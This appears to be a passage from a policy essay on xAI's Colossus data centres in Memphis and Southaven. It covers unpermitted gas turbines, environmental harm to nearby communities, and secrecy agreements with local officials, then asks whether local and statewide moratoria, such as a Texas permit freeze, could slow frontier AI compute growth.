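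Judge Brown rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional. These suits matter most when regulators side with the company, as Mississippi's regulators did. No comparable law lets a citizen sue a developer for releasing a model without enough testing.

### Where the power runs out

xAI's move to Southaven put the turbines under a different regulator. Within five miles of the Colossus 2 site, about 94% of the residents on the Tennessee side are Black, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. They live near turbines that Mississippi permits, and they can't vote for anyone in Mississippi. This fits the argument of Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI's environmental harm falls mostly on marginalised communities while a few well-resourced organisations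 get the benefits.

Secrecy also leaves residents less time to object. A Southaven alderman signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before xAI revealed the project. By the time neighbours complained about the noise in November 2025, the first turbines had been there for about three months. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google have started to drop such agreements.

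Officials sometimes fail to get promises in writing. xAI said it would build a water recycling plant in Memphis, but the city never obtained a binding agreement and the company paused construction. Finishing the plant would cost about $100 million, less than Anthropic pays in three days to rent Colossus capacity. The city attorney admitted that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

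Poorer places find it harder to refuse data centres or sue over them. Southaven's mayor expected the expansion to bring the city, county and schools about $60 million in extra revenue. After residents protested, Memphis began reserving a quarter of the property tax from xAI's sites, up to $100 million, for nearby neighbourhoods. At the White House in September, technology executives agreed to offer communities money for schools or help with energy costs, Rugaber and colleagues report. Earthjustice doesn't charge clients for lawsuits, but a small group of lawyers can't take every case.

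An air permit also covers only emissions. People at the Southaven hearing could object to the exhaust, but the regulator had no power to consider the dangers of Grok itself. Yet the Justice Department defended the turbines by claiming that Grok was too important for them to stop.

### Could local refusals slow the frontier?

Local moratoria have had little effect so far. SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with moratoria, but expected only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Many moratoria cover the wrong site or the wrong permit, or expire before the developer needs approval.

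This is closer to Data Center Watch's count than it looks. The 120 disputes in the first half of 2026 involved about $198 billion. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about 5 gigawatts, or more if the $198 billion excludes chips. Data Center Watch also includes projects that neighbours blocked without a moratorium, some of which might never have gone ahead even without opposition.

Statewide freezes could matter much more. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas, and most of the total is not yet under construction. The Texas freeze includes air permits, so developers can't avoid the queue for the grid by bringing their own turbines, as xAI did. The state's grid operator plans to report by 10 December on the projects waiting to connect. The freeze would last about three months if permits resumed soon after the report, or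 about eight if the state waited until the legislative session ends in May.

Even a long freeze would only slow the growth of computing power, not stop frontier training. xAI trained Grok 4 on about as many chips as Colossus 1 holds, and the leading developers already have access to several sites of that size. They also need approval in only a few places, so opponents would have to block them nearly everywhere.

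A pause on new sites would probably favour companies that already have sites with power. Suppose one company runs 2 gigawatts of data centres and plans to add 2 more, while a newcomer has none and plans to build half a gigawatt. During a year-long pause, the first company would still have its 2 gigawatts and the newcomer would have nothing. *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters, adds that companies can easily evade a ban on new sites by expanding their existing campuses.

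Scarcity could raise costs for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware, while SpaceX and the hyperscalers earn more from renting it out, so the winners would not necessarily be the leading AI developers. A moratorium that also covered expansions would treat owners and newcomers more equally, but it would disrupt far more construction. Conditions on building, such as paying for grid upgrades or quieter cooling, let projects continue, though a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.
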